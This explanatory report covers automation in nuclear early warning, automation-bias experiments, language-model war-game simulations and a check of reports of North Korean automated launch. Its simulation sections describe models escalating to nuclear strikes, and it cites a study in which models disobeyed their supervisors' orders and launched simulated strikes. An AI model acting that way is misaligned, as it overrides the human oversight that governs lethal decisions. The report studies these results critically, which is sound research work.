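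The cause of the alarm on 3 June 1980 is much clearer. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly changing some of the zeros to 2s. At 2:26 a.m., the displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon noticed that the displays at different command posts showed different numbers, that the numbers made no sense as an attack, and that no sensor had detected anything. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to find the source of the fault, it caused another alarm.

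No threshold could have prevented the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, because the false data entered after the stage where the system applies thresholds. Afterwards, NORAD stopped using a filler message that looked like a warning. It also built a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO.

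In both cases officers discovered the error by checking the sensors, which the fault had not affected. Comparing two kinds of sensor can also catch errors in the sensors themselves. A sunlit cloud that fools a satellite does not return a missile's radar echo, and the moon, which set off a warning radar in Greenland in 1960, has no rocket exhaust for a satellite to detect. A state can make this comparison only if it has both kinds of sensor and both are working. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) judged that Russia could detect a massive attack but could not rely on its system to detect individual launches. In March 2025, *Early warning*, on his blog Russian strategic nuclear forces, reported that Russia seemed to be down to three warning satellites.

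Even good sensors can't always show what a rocket is for. In January 1995 Russian radars tracked a Norwegian–American research rocket launched to study the Northern Lights. It dropped its nosecone and a spent stage much as an American Trident submarine missile does. Forden and colleagues think the radar computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at that pattern. Russia's satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields, which probably helped its leaders decide that this wasn't the start of a larger attack.

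### What a trained classifier changes

An engineer who writes a rule for recognising a Trident has to choose the features and their limits. With a trained classifier, the limits come from examples, and often the features do too. One of the simplest kinds calculates a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁ × speed + w₂ × altitude + w₃ × brightness + b

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until known missiles score close to 1 and other objects close to 0. Anyone can read three weights, but a large neural network may have millions, and they may act on patterns in the raw data that nobody has named. This can be an advantage, because a network trained on enough examples might separate exhaust from reflected sunlight by the way each flickers, even if no engineer had thought to write that rule.

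A trained classifier's errors are harder to predict, however. With a fixed threshold and known noise, an engineer can calculate the false-alarm rate, as in the example above. With a classifier, engineers have to estimate the rate by testing. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, they need about three million independent cases without a false alarm, and the result applies only to inputs like the ones they tested. Rautenbach reports that rotating the objects in a picture was enough to mislead some of the best image classifiers.

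The formula shows one way a classifier can fail on unfamiliar data. If *w₃* is positive, a brighter object gets a higher score. A reflection brighter than any missile in the training data could therefore score higher than a real missile, making the false detection look more certain than a true one. Scanning the same reflection again would give the same wrong answer.

Test launches only partly make up for the lack of data on real nuclear attacks. They supply plenty of data on older missiles, but data on newer ones may have to be simulated, and a test launch can't show how a war would begin.

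Because attacks are so rare, even a very good classifier would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one had examined the 78 possible threats that led to conferences in 1979 and wrongly passed 1% of them as attacks. That is 0.78 false alarms a year. If the chance of a real attack that year was 1 in 1,000, and the classifier was certain to detect it, the share of alarms that were real would be

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.78) ≈ 1 in 780

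If a classifier raised a tenth as many false alarms, still only about one in 79 of its alarms would be real. A larger share would be real in a crisis, when an attack is more likely, but nobody knows how much larger.

### What is in service and what is planned

Pathfinder, NORAD's software for merging sensor data, remains the clearest public example of machine learning in use for warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections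 that analysts might miss. These two projects show what the military wants, but they aren't evidence that it already uses such technology.

Official statements are also mostly about the future. Hays quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions. Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" makes this a broad promise. Software that deletes a doubtful track before any officer sees it affects what the president hears, so a strict reading would require someone to check the deletions.

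There is more evidence of AI in military intelligence. Isabelle Williams writes in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. But the wars she cites, in Ukraine and Iran, are conventional. In the Iran war, the United States used Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. Maven is in service and has been used at scale, but finding targets for conventional strikes is a different job from deciding whether a nuclear attack has begun.

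### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Michael Horowitz raised it in 2019 as an objection to an American dead hand. He has since helped test for it in future army officers, who did better than his objection might suggest.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The public sample came from a 2022 survey and was limited to people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study randomly varied whether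 the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's would follow it. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested, but it made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but Petrov's satellites also came with assurances that their designers had ruled out false alarms.

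The comparison is less clear because the public averaged 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets averaged 77%. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, so it may be wrong to call that bias. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in their training and in when they took part, so the experiment can't show that a West Point education caused the difference. It also didn't test whether people miss a threat because the machine has raised no alarm, which in missile warning would mean missing an attack.

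Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful. The number of rounds analysed is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes many in which the AI agreed with the person's correct first answer and the person kept it, which isn't aversion.

A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis came much closer to Petrov's situation. Its 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators in each and a limit of one minute and 45 seconds. They estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned the outcome. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but some participants had an AI adviser that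 put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The researcher had written the AI's assessments in advance.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| AI that had been right in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

These percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so the main result depends on a few decisions in one scenario. About two thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and no one taking a survey believes their answer will kill millions of people. The experiment had no group with a human adviser, so it can't rule out that people would have followed any source with a perfect record.

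Trusting an automated system too little can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. Hays treats the *Vincennes* disaster as a case of automation displacing deliberation, but Kahn and colleagues attribute it to too little trust in the machine. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

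The effect of a single earlier mistake in the thesis experiment is still worth taking seriously because it is consistent with other research. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving warning systems could therefore make officers more likely to trust them too much. In 1979 American officers assessed 78 possible threats, none of which was an attack, so they had plenty of practice at doubting the display. If better software removed nearly all of those cases, the next generation of officers might never see it fail, and commanders would have to stage failures in training.

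## What language models do in military planning and crisis simulations

A language model can give an officer two pages on what a missile launch means and how to respond. That brings it closer to the decision than any sensor software, such as a classifier that scores a single object. Armed forces already use language models widely for staff work, though no public evidence shows that any state has given one a part in launching nuclear weapons. Researchers have also had models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The results are sometimes alarming, but they are evidence about the advice models might give, not about dead-hand systems.

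### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's answers and developers train it further to produce answers like the ones people preferred.

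The pick is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. If the model gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the model is completing the sentence "We should now…" and the only candidates are "negotiate", "mobilise" and "strike", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, "strike" comes up about once in 11 answers. At 0.5, it's about once in 63, and near zero the model almost always picks "negotiate".

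A low temperature makes the answer to a given prompt more predictable, but it doesn't make the answer right, and a change of wording can still alter the scores. An inspector can't check every wording in advance. The rule-based system with five yes-or-no inputs had 32 possible states, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and a military briefing runs to thousands of tokens.

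Developers can turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out the commands it writes, such as commands to search a database or send a message, and returns the results to it. They could give the same model access to a map archive or a transmitter.

As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Unlike a mathematical proof, which can be checked line by line, a judgement about an adversary's intentions cannot be checked until the adversary acts.

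### Where armed forces use them

Most of the public evidence is American. In July 2023 the US Defense Department was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. The department, also called the Department of War, now offers language models to its whole workforce. In December 2025 it gave staff access to Google's Gemini through a new platform, GenAI.mil (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). By June 2026, according to the Department of War (2026), more than 1.6 million people had used the platform and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Military versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed (Fortune, 2026).

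Officials describe mostly office work. According to DefenseScoop, the military ChatGPT is meant for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested using it to reconcile supply and maintenance records and draft transport requirements. OpenAI and Pentagon officials also said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. The plan at the launch was broader. The Pentagon's technology chief then listed "warfighting" as one of three main uses, alongside organisational work and intelligence (DefenseScoop, 2025).

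Planners can also ask a language model for courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for a commander to compare. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) give the example of an officer at US European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. They report that developers are already working on such tools for senior officials.

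Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The nuclear example they give is cybersecurity for the command system. In August 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, described modernising nuclear command and integrating AI as parts of the same effort, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. He listed them as separate items, so the remark doesn't show that AI is being built into nuclear command.

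American law also discourages automated launch. Hays quotes a policy statement in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use; North Korea and Israel have not. These statements don't rule out a secret project, especially in a state that publishes little about its forces. But nobody has yet made public any evidence that a country has put a language model in its launch circuit.

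### Eight countries run by one model

The best-known simulation is by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight agents, all running on the same language model, each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every agent read about the state of the world, wrote its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with no crisis, an invasion or a cyberattack. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times and did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

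The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike and added up each country's scores for each day. All five models showed some escalation at the start, and none showed a statistically significant decline over the 14 days. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single day.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up only about 0.1% to 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-3.5, playing the country Red, once launched a nuclear attack on its rival Purple because Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, chose nuclear strikes in about 7% of its actions and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base had not been trained with human feedback, and Rivera and colleagues stress that it does not represent the models companies release. They included it partly because users can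 sometimes undo that training in released models.

The escalation score is a poor guide to how dangerously a model behaves. In the scenario without a crisis, GPT-4 averaged a score of 9.8 but took no violent actions. Llama 2 averaged 4.4, with about six violent actions and 0.4 nuclear strikes per simulation. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions as Llama 2, and many minor actions can add up to a higher score than a few severe ones. Anyone comparing models needs the counts of violent and nuclear actions as well as the score.

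Some of the conflict also came from the instructions, which gave several countries clashing goals. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adequately test models without such goals, and they call the work a proof of concept. All five models are now several generations old.

### Fifty words of instruction

Elbaum and Panter rebuilt the same game in 2025 to see whether an ordinary user could make a model less aggressive. They tested five changes on Mistral-7B, a small open model, running the scenario without a crisis ten times for each change. Two of the changes lowered the model's temperature, and the other three each added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

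| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model about escalation had little effect, but making it write about de-escalation before acting had a large effect and reduced nuclear attacks to zero. Because the starting rate was only 0.08 attacks per country, or about six across all ten simulations, the fall in the overall score is stronger evidence of that effect than the fall in nuclear attacks.

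Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their result supports a narrower claim, that users can steer this model in this game. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected it to escalate faster than the models in the original study. Yet its score of 6.37 was below those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the same scenario, so the test may not have been as hard as they intended. The game also didn't measure whether a country achieved its goals, and a leader who gave in to every demand would get a low escalation score.

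If a 50-word instruction can make a model more cautious, a different instruction could presumably make it more aggressive. In a military deployment, whoever writes the standing instructions may affect the model's advice as much as whoever chooses the model.

### A crisis with a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much more detailed game. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

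Nuclear use was common. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. A game in which a model played itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

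GPT-5.2's 14% in the last column represents two games, and the model did not choose all-out war in either. Payne had included a small chance that the program would replace a chosen move with a more extreme one, to represent miscommunication or technical failure. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program changed both to all-out war. In Gemini's single case, the model chose all-out war itself. These accidents occurred in 86% of games, so they may have raised some of the other figures too.

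Time pressure seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior greatly. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and won none of its four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched on the next, just before time ran out. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look safe. However, Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

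In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Payne suggests that training may make models reluctant to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as fatal to their reputation. The game's design could also explain this, because every match ended with a winner and the instructions described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk and unpredictable. A model that plays such a leader aggressively is playing the role it was given, and it might advise a real government differently.

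### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The largest test came in August 2026 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses separate multiple-choice questions instead of a long game. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country made the decision and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

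In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

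The models' answers often changed between runs of the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of the prompts. Every run used a temperature of 1. A lower temperature might have made the answers more consistent, but many users of ordinary chatbots never change the setting.

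Because a model's answers can vary between runs, users can repeat a question until they get the answer they want. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on a question. An officer who asks five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. If the officer includes only that answer in the briefing, the commander can't tell how often the model recommended something else.

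The models' answers depended more on which country was making the decision than on the added sentences. Averaged across models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most eight percentage points, in DeepSeek. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling the differences between countries bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model that recommends more threats for Pakistan may be describing its doctrine correctly. The benchmark can't show whether the model is doing that or repeating a stereotype.

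The study also had no human comparison, so it does not show whether specialists would have chosen nuclear threats more or less often. The options left out consulting allies, sending a private signal and asking for more information, all common in a real crisis. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of the alternatives the models wrote combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

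### What the simulations measure

The four studies give very different figures for nuclear use, partly because they count different things.

| Study | Nuclear use | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 0% to 0.2%; about 7% for GPT-4-Base | actions |
| Elbaum and Panter | about 0.25% before any changes | actions |
| Payne | 64% to 86% | each model's appearances in games |
| Jensen and colleagues | under 2% | recommendations |

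A model has many chances to cross the nuclear threshold in a game with dozens of moves, but only one in a benchmark question. Payne's models were also playing to win. His figures and the benchmark's can both be right, but neither set estimates how often a language model would start a nuclear war.

The four studies are even less useful as evidence about dead hands. They measure what a model chooses when researchers ask it to act for a leader. The danger of a system like Perimeter lies in false or misread signals and in how its crew responds to them. Perimeter makes no judgments about its reputation or an approaching deadline. It is therefore a category error to cite Payne's results as evidence that Perimeter is likely to fire, or Claude's clean record in the benchmark as evidence that an automated launch system could be safe. The closest thing to a launch fault in any of the studies is Payne's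 accident rule, and Payne chose how often it applied.

The studies would become relevant to launch systems if a state gave a language model the power to decide on retaliation. Even then, engineers would need to test the whole system with its real instructions, sensor data and connections. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but that no comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. They also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which newer models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent it. That finding is a good reason to keep such models away from launch authority, but it is not evidence about rule-based systems that use relays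 and timers.

Advice from language models may matter more than launch systems. Perimeter can act only after a nuclear explosion, by which time deterrence has failed. A language model can influence a crisis from the first day, when leaders are deciding whether to raise alert levels or make a threat. Rivera and colleagues think models are more likely to advise leaders than to act alone, but warn that people who come to rely on the advice could follow it with little thought. The frequent threats may therefore be the benchmark's most worrying result, because nuclear threats may begin to look routine if planning tools keep listing them among the reasonable options.

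Agahi cites the February 2026 conventional strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. A language model's summary of a nuclear crisis could pass on a mistake in the same way, and good writing could make the mistake more persuasive.

Researchers don't yet know how much such advice would change a leader's decision, because none of the four studies included a person who read it. A 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China war game, but the game had no nuclear options and the experts played without advice from the models. The experiments on automation bias don't settle the question either, because they used simpler tasks or amateur participants. A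 more useful experiment would give experienced planning staffs the same nuclear crisis with and without a language model, and record which options reached the commander and which one the commander chose.

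## How to check a report that a state has automated nuclear launch

In May 2026 news outlets in several countries reported that North Korea had amended its constitution so that its nuclear weapons would launch automatically if an enemy killed Kim Jong Un. North Korea had amended its constitution, but the constitution has no clause on automatic launch. The sentence the outlets quoted comes from a law passed in September 2022, and even that sentence doesn't show that North Korea has handed the launch decision to a machine.

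### Tracing the quotation

The British newspaper The Telegraph seems to have published the story first, on 8 May. The News International ran an agency version the next day under the same headline, *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026). That version cites a briefing by South Korea's National Intelligence Service and presents the change as a response to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, earlier in the year.

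That version gives two reasons for doubt. It attributes the quoted sentence to "Article 3 of the nuclear policy law", not to the constitution. It also quotes Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, as saying that this "may have been policy before", although he too accepts that it is now in the constitution. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, which credits The Telegraph, omits both clues and attributes the sentence only to an "updated provision".

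*North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) quotes the 2022 wording, as does The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, which took it from the North Korean state news agency, KCNA.

| Part of the sentence | September 2022 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The command system is "placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces" | The command system is "placed in danger by hostile forces' attacks" |
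| Response | A strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" | A strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" |
| Basis | An "operation plan decided in advance" | Not quoted |

The difference in the first row seems to come from two translations of the same Korean text. The headline was also old, since We Are The Mighty published *North Korea will automatically launch its nuclear arsenal* a month after the law passed. The missing phrase in the last row matters more, because officers could carry out a plan decided in advance.

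The agency version calls Article 3 "revised". That was a fair description in 2022, when the law replaced one from 2013, so the agency's wording is not evidence that North Korea also amended the law in 2026.

A rule from probability theory shows how little the May reports should have changed anyone's mind about North Korean machinery:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | launch is automated) / P(report | launch is not automated)

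A newspaper could quote a sentence from 2022 just as easily whether or not North Korea had automated anything since. The story is therefore about equally likely in either case, and a reader who put the chance of an automated system at 5% before reading it should still put it at about 5% afterwards.

### What the constitution provides

Reporters could check North Korea's revised constitution before The Telegraph's story came out. The South Korean news agency Yonhap reviewed the text on 6 May at a press conference in Seoul's unification ministry, according to News 1st's *North Korea Grants Kim Command Over Nuclear Forces* (2026). North Korea posted the full text on its official web portal, Naenara, in November, according to Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026). The posted text matches the version Seoul had obtained, according to a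 South Korean newspaper cited in Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026).

Two articles deal with nuclear weapons in the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, which follows the earlier release. Article 56 describes the country as a "responsible nuclear-weapon state" that develops nuclear weapons to deter war and guarantee its existence. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim's main state office, and says the chairman "may delegate" the power to use them to a national nuclear command body. Sputnik's *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the November text, describes the same power to delegate. The translation does not contain the word "automatically", but it only summarises five articles on parliamentary procedure and omits the next two.

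Specialists disagree about how much of this is new. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) compares Article 89 with the 2023 constitution, which gave the chairman command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear forces separately. It calls the new clause North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. *Quick Take* (2026), from 38 North, a website about North Korea, says it is "highly probable" that the clause changes nothing in practice, because the 2022 law already provided for passing authority down.

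The disagreement is about what "automatically" meant in the 2022 law. If it meant that other people would act in Kim's place, North Korea announced a form of delegation in 2022. If it meant that a machine would act, delegation first appeared in the 2026 clause.

Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* gives a more defensible version of the May story. Its headline is misleading, but the article distinguishes the constitution, which lets Kim delegate authority, from the law, which orders an automatic strike. Together they could give the head of the nuclear command a legal basis to retaliate after Kim's death. That would be a significant legal change even if no equipment had changed. The legal basis would still depend on Kim having delegated the authority, which Article 89 allows but doesn't require.

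### The five questions

The 2022 clause, in Article 3, concerns deciding, one of the four jobs in a nuclear command system. It is an instruction for when Kim may be unable to choose, and it is separate from the law's rules on when he may order a strike. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists five situations in which the law permits a strike, including an imminent attack on the leadership. In those situations Kim is alive and can choose.

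Neither the quoted clause nor Article 89 mentions a computer, sensor or software, so they provide no evidence about the technology. The word "automatically" doesn't show that a machine is involved, because people also use it for rules that humans carry out. In football, for example, a second yellow card means an automatic dismissal, but the referee still has to send the player off.

The trigger is danger to the command system, which is broader than the headlines suggested because it could arise while Kim is alive. Ankit Panda, a specialist on North Korea's nuclear forces, reads the clause as a warning against killing Kim or cutting him off from his forces, whether by cyberattack or conventional attack (in 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*). A report that mentions only assassination omits some of the likelier ways a war could trigger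 the plan.

The trigger is also vague. Instruments can register the conditions reported for Perimeter, such as a flash, a ground shock and a dead link, but they can't register "danger" or "hostile forces". Either a person has to judge whether such a condition holds, or engineers have to replace it with a narrower one that a sensor can measure. A public law might well leave such details to a secret plan, so the vagueness is only modest evidence that people would make the judgement.

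The main dispute is over who or what acts last. On one reading, "automatically" refers to standing orders: Kim has already approved a plan, and his subordinates carry it out without asking again when the condition is met. Panda expected something like this in 2022, when, according to The Business Standard, he said that a technical dead hand seemed unlikely for the time being and that he expected North Korea to rely on "organizational steps". For example, the party's first secretary might confirm that Kim had died in the war, and that confirmation would release the weapons.

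Lee Sangkyu, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, makes the best case for an automated system in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. He links the clause to South Korean plans to strike the North's leadership and main military facilities in retaliation for an attack. To deter such a strike, the North has to be able to retaliate even after its command system has stopped working. Lee thinks it may be "excessive" to infer that Kim has given subordinates launch authority in advance, and considers a system like Perimeter more likely.

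Kim's style of rule gives this reading some support. The law gives him "all decisive powers concerning nuclear weapons", according to TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status*. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, the South Korean scholar Jun Bong-geun expects the body that assists Kim to have a purely nominal role. If Kim won't share authority in peacetime, he may not want generals to hold it in a war either.

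Lee's argument, however, has two weaknesses. He puts the phrase "automated nuclear strike system" in quotation marks, as if it came from the law, but in KCNA's English sentence the strike is automatic, and the only "system" is the command system under attack. Perimeter, which he takes as the model for a North Korean system, probably relies on a crew for the final decision, so a North Korean copy might too. Lee expects North Korea to try to build such a system only "in the long term".

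Standing orders fit the published texts better. They explain the plan decided in advance and the vague condition, and Article 89 provides for a body of people who could receive the authority. None of this rules out a machine, and a mixed arrangement is possible, in which sensors determine when a crew receives authority. The texts also leave several practical matters open:

- Nobody outside North Korea knows whether Kim has already delegated his authority, or would only do so in a crisis. The Institute for the Study of War calls his willingness to delegate unclear.
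- It is uncertain who would decide. Kim, Park and Reddy (2026), in *North Korea's amended constitution redefines borders and rejects reunification*, described the recipient of the authority as an official other than Kim, while the translated clause has a body. One official can act faster than a committee, but nobody else would have to agree.
- Neither text explains how the people in charge would confirm that an attack had happened, or whether they could refuse to launch.

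The last of the five questions is what evidence shows that the system has been built. For North Korea, the only evidence is a law and a constitution. These are good evidence of what North Korea wants its adversaries to believe. But the threat might deter an attack on Kim even if no automated system existed, so its publication is weak evidence that one does. For Perimeter, American intelligence tracked a test of the launch relay in 1984. A similar North Korean test would be evidence of a technical system, and an exercise in which missile units practised firing after losing contact with Pyongyang would be evidence of standing orders. The news agencies' versions of the Telegraph's story mention no such test or exercise.

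### Was Cold War automation AI?

Just as the May reports attached an old sentence to a new document, debates about nuclear AI often attach a current label to Cold War machinery. Replying to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand, Reiner and Wehsener wrote in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019) that various types of AI "have long been integrated" into American and Russian nuclear command. They meant automated detection and early warning, which they said used tools that counted as cutting-edge AI at the time.

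There is a good case for calling rule-based systems AI. Some of the best-known AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which followed rules written by people. Stanford's MYCIN used several hundred if-then rules to identify likely bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. AI researchers regarded it as AI, and it would be odd to overrule them now because later programs learn from data. If only the newest methods counted, every technique would stop being AI once it became familiar, and no one could describe a country as having long experience with AI.

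This defence works better for MYCIN than for the nuclear systems. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 workshop proposal. The United States was designing its first missile-warning radars at about the same time, and their filters came from statistics and radar engineering, not from AI research. Perimeter was built when expert systems were at their most popular, but its known rules contain no specialist knowledge to reason with. They are closer to the interlock that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open. Reiner and Wehsener do not name any Cold War warning system that its designers called AI.

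Even if the label "AI" is historically correct, a fact about one kind of AI isn't necessarily true of another. Readers can check a claim by replacing "AI" with the name of a particular technology. "AI has long been part of nuclear command" is true of signal processing but false of language models, so it doesn't show that adding language models would continue an old practice.

Reiner and Wehsener mostly avoid this mistake. They want a debate about machine learning, and most of their article is about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. But they also write that AI will enter American nuclear command "if for no other reason" than that it is already there. That argument works only if "AI" means the same thing both times, because the filters in a 1950s radar are no reason to expect that its replacement will use a neural network.

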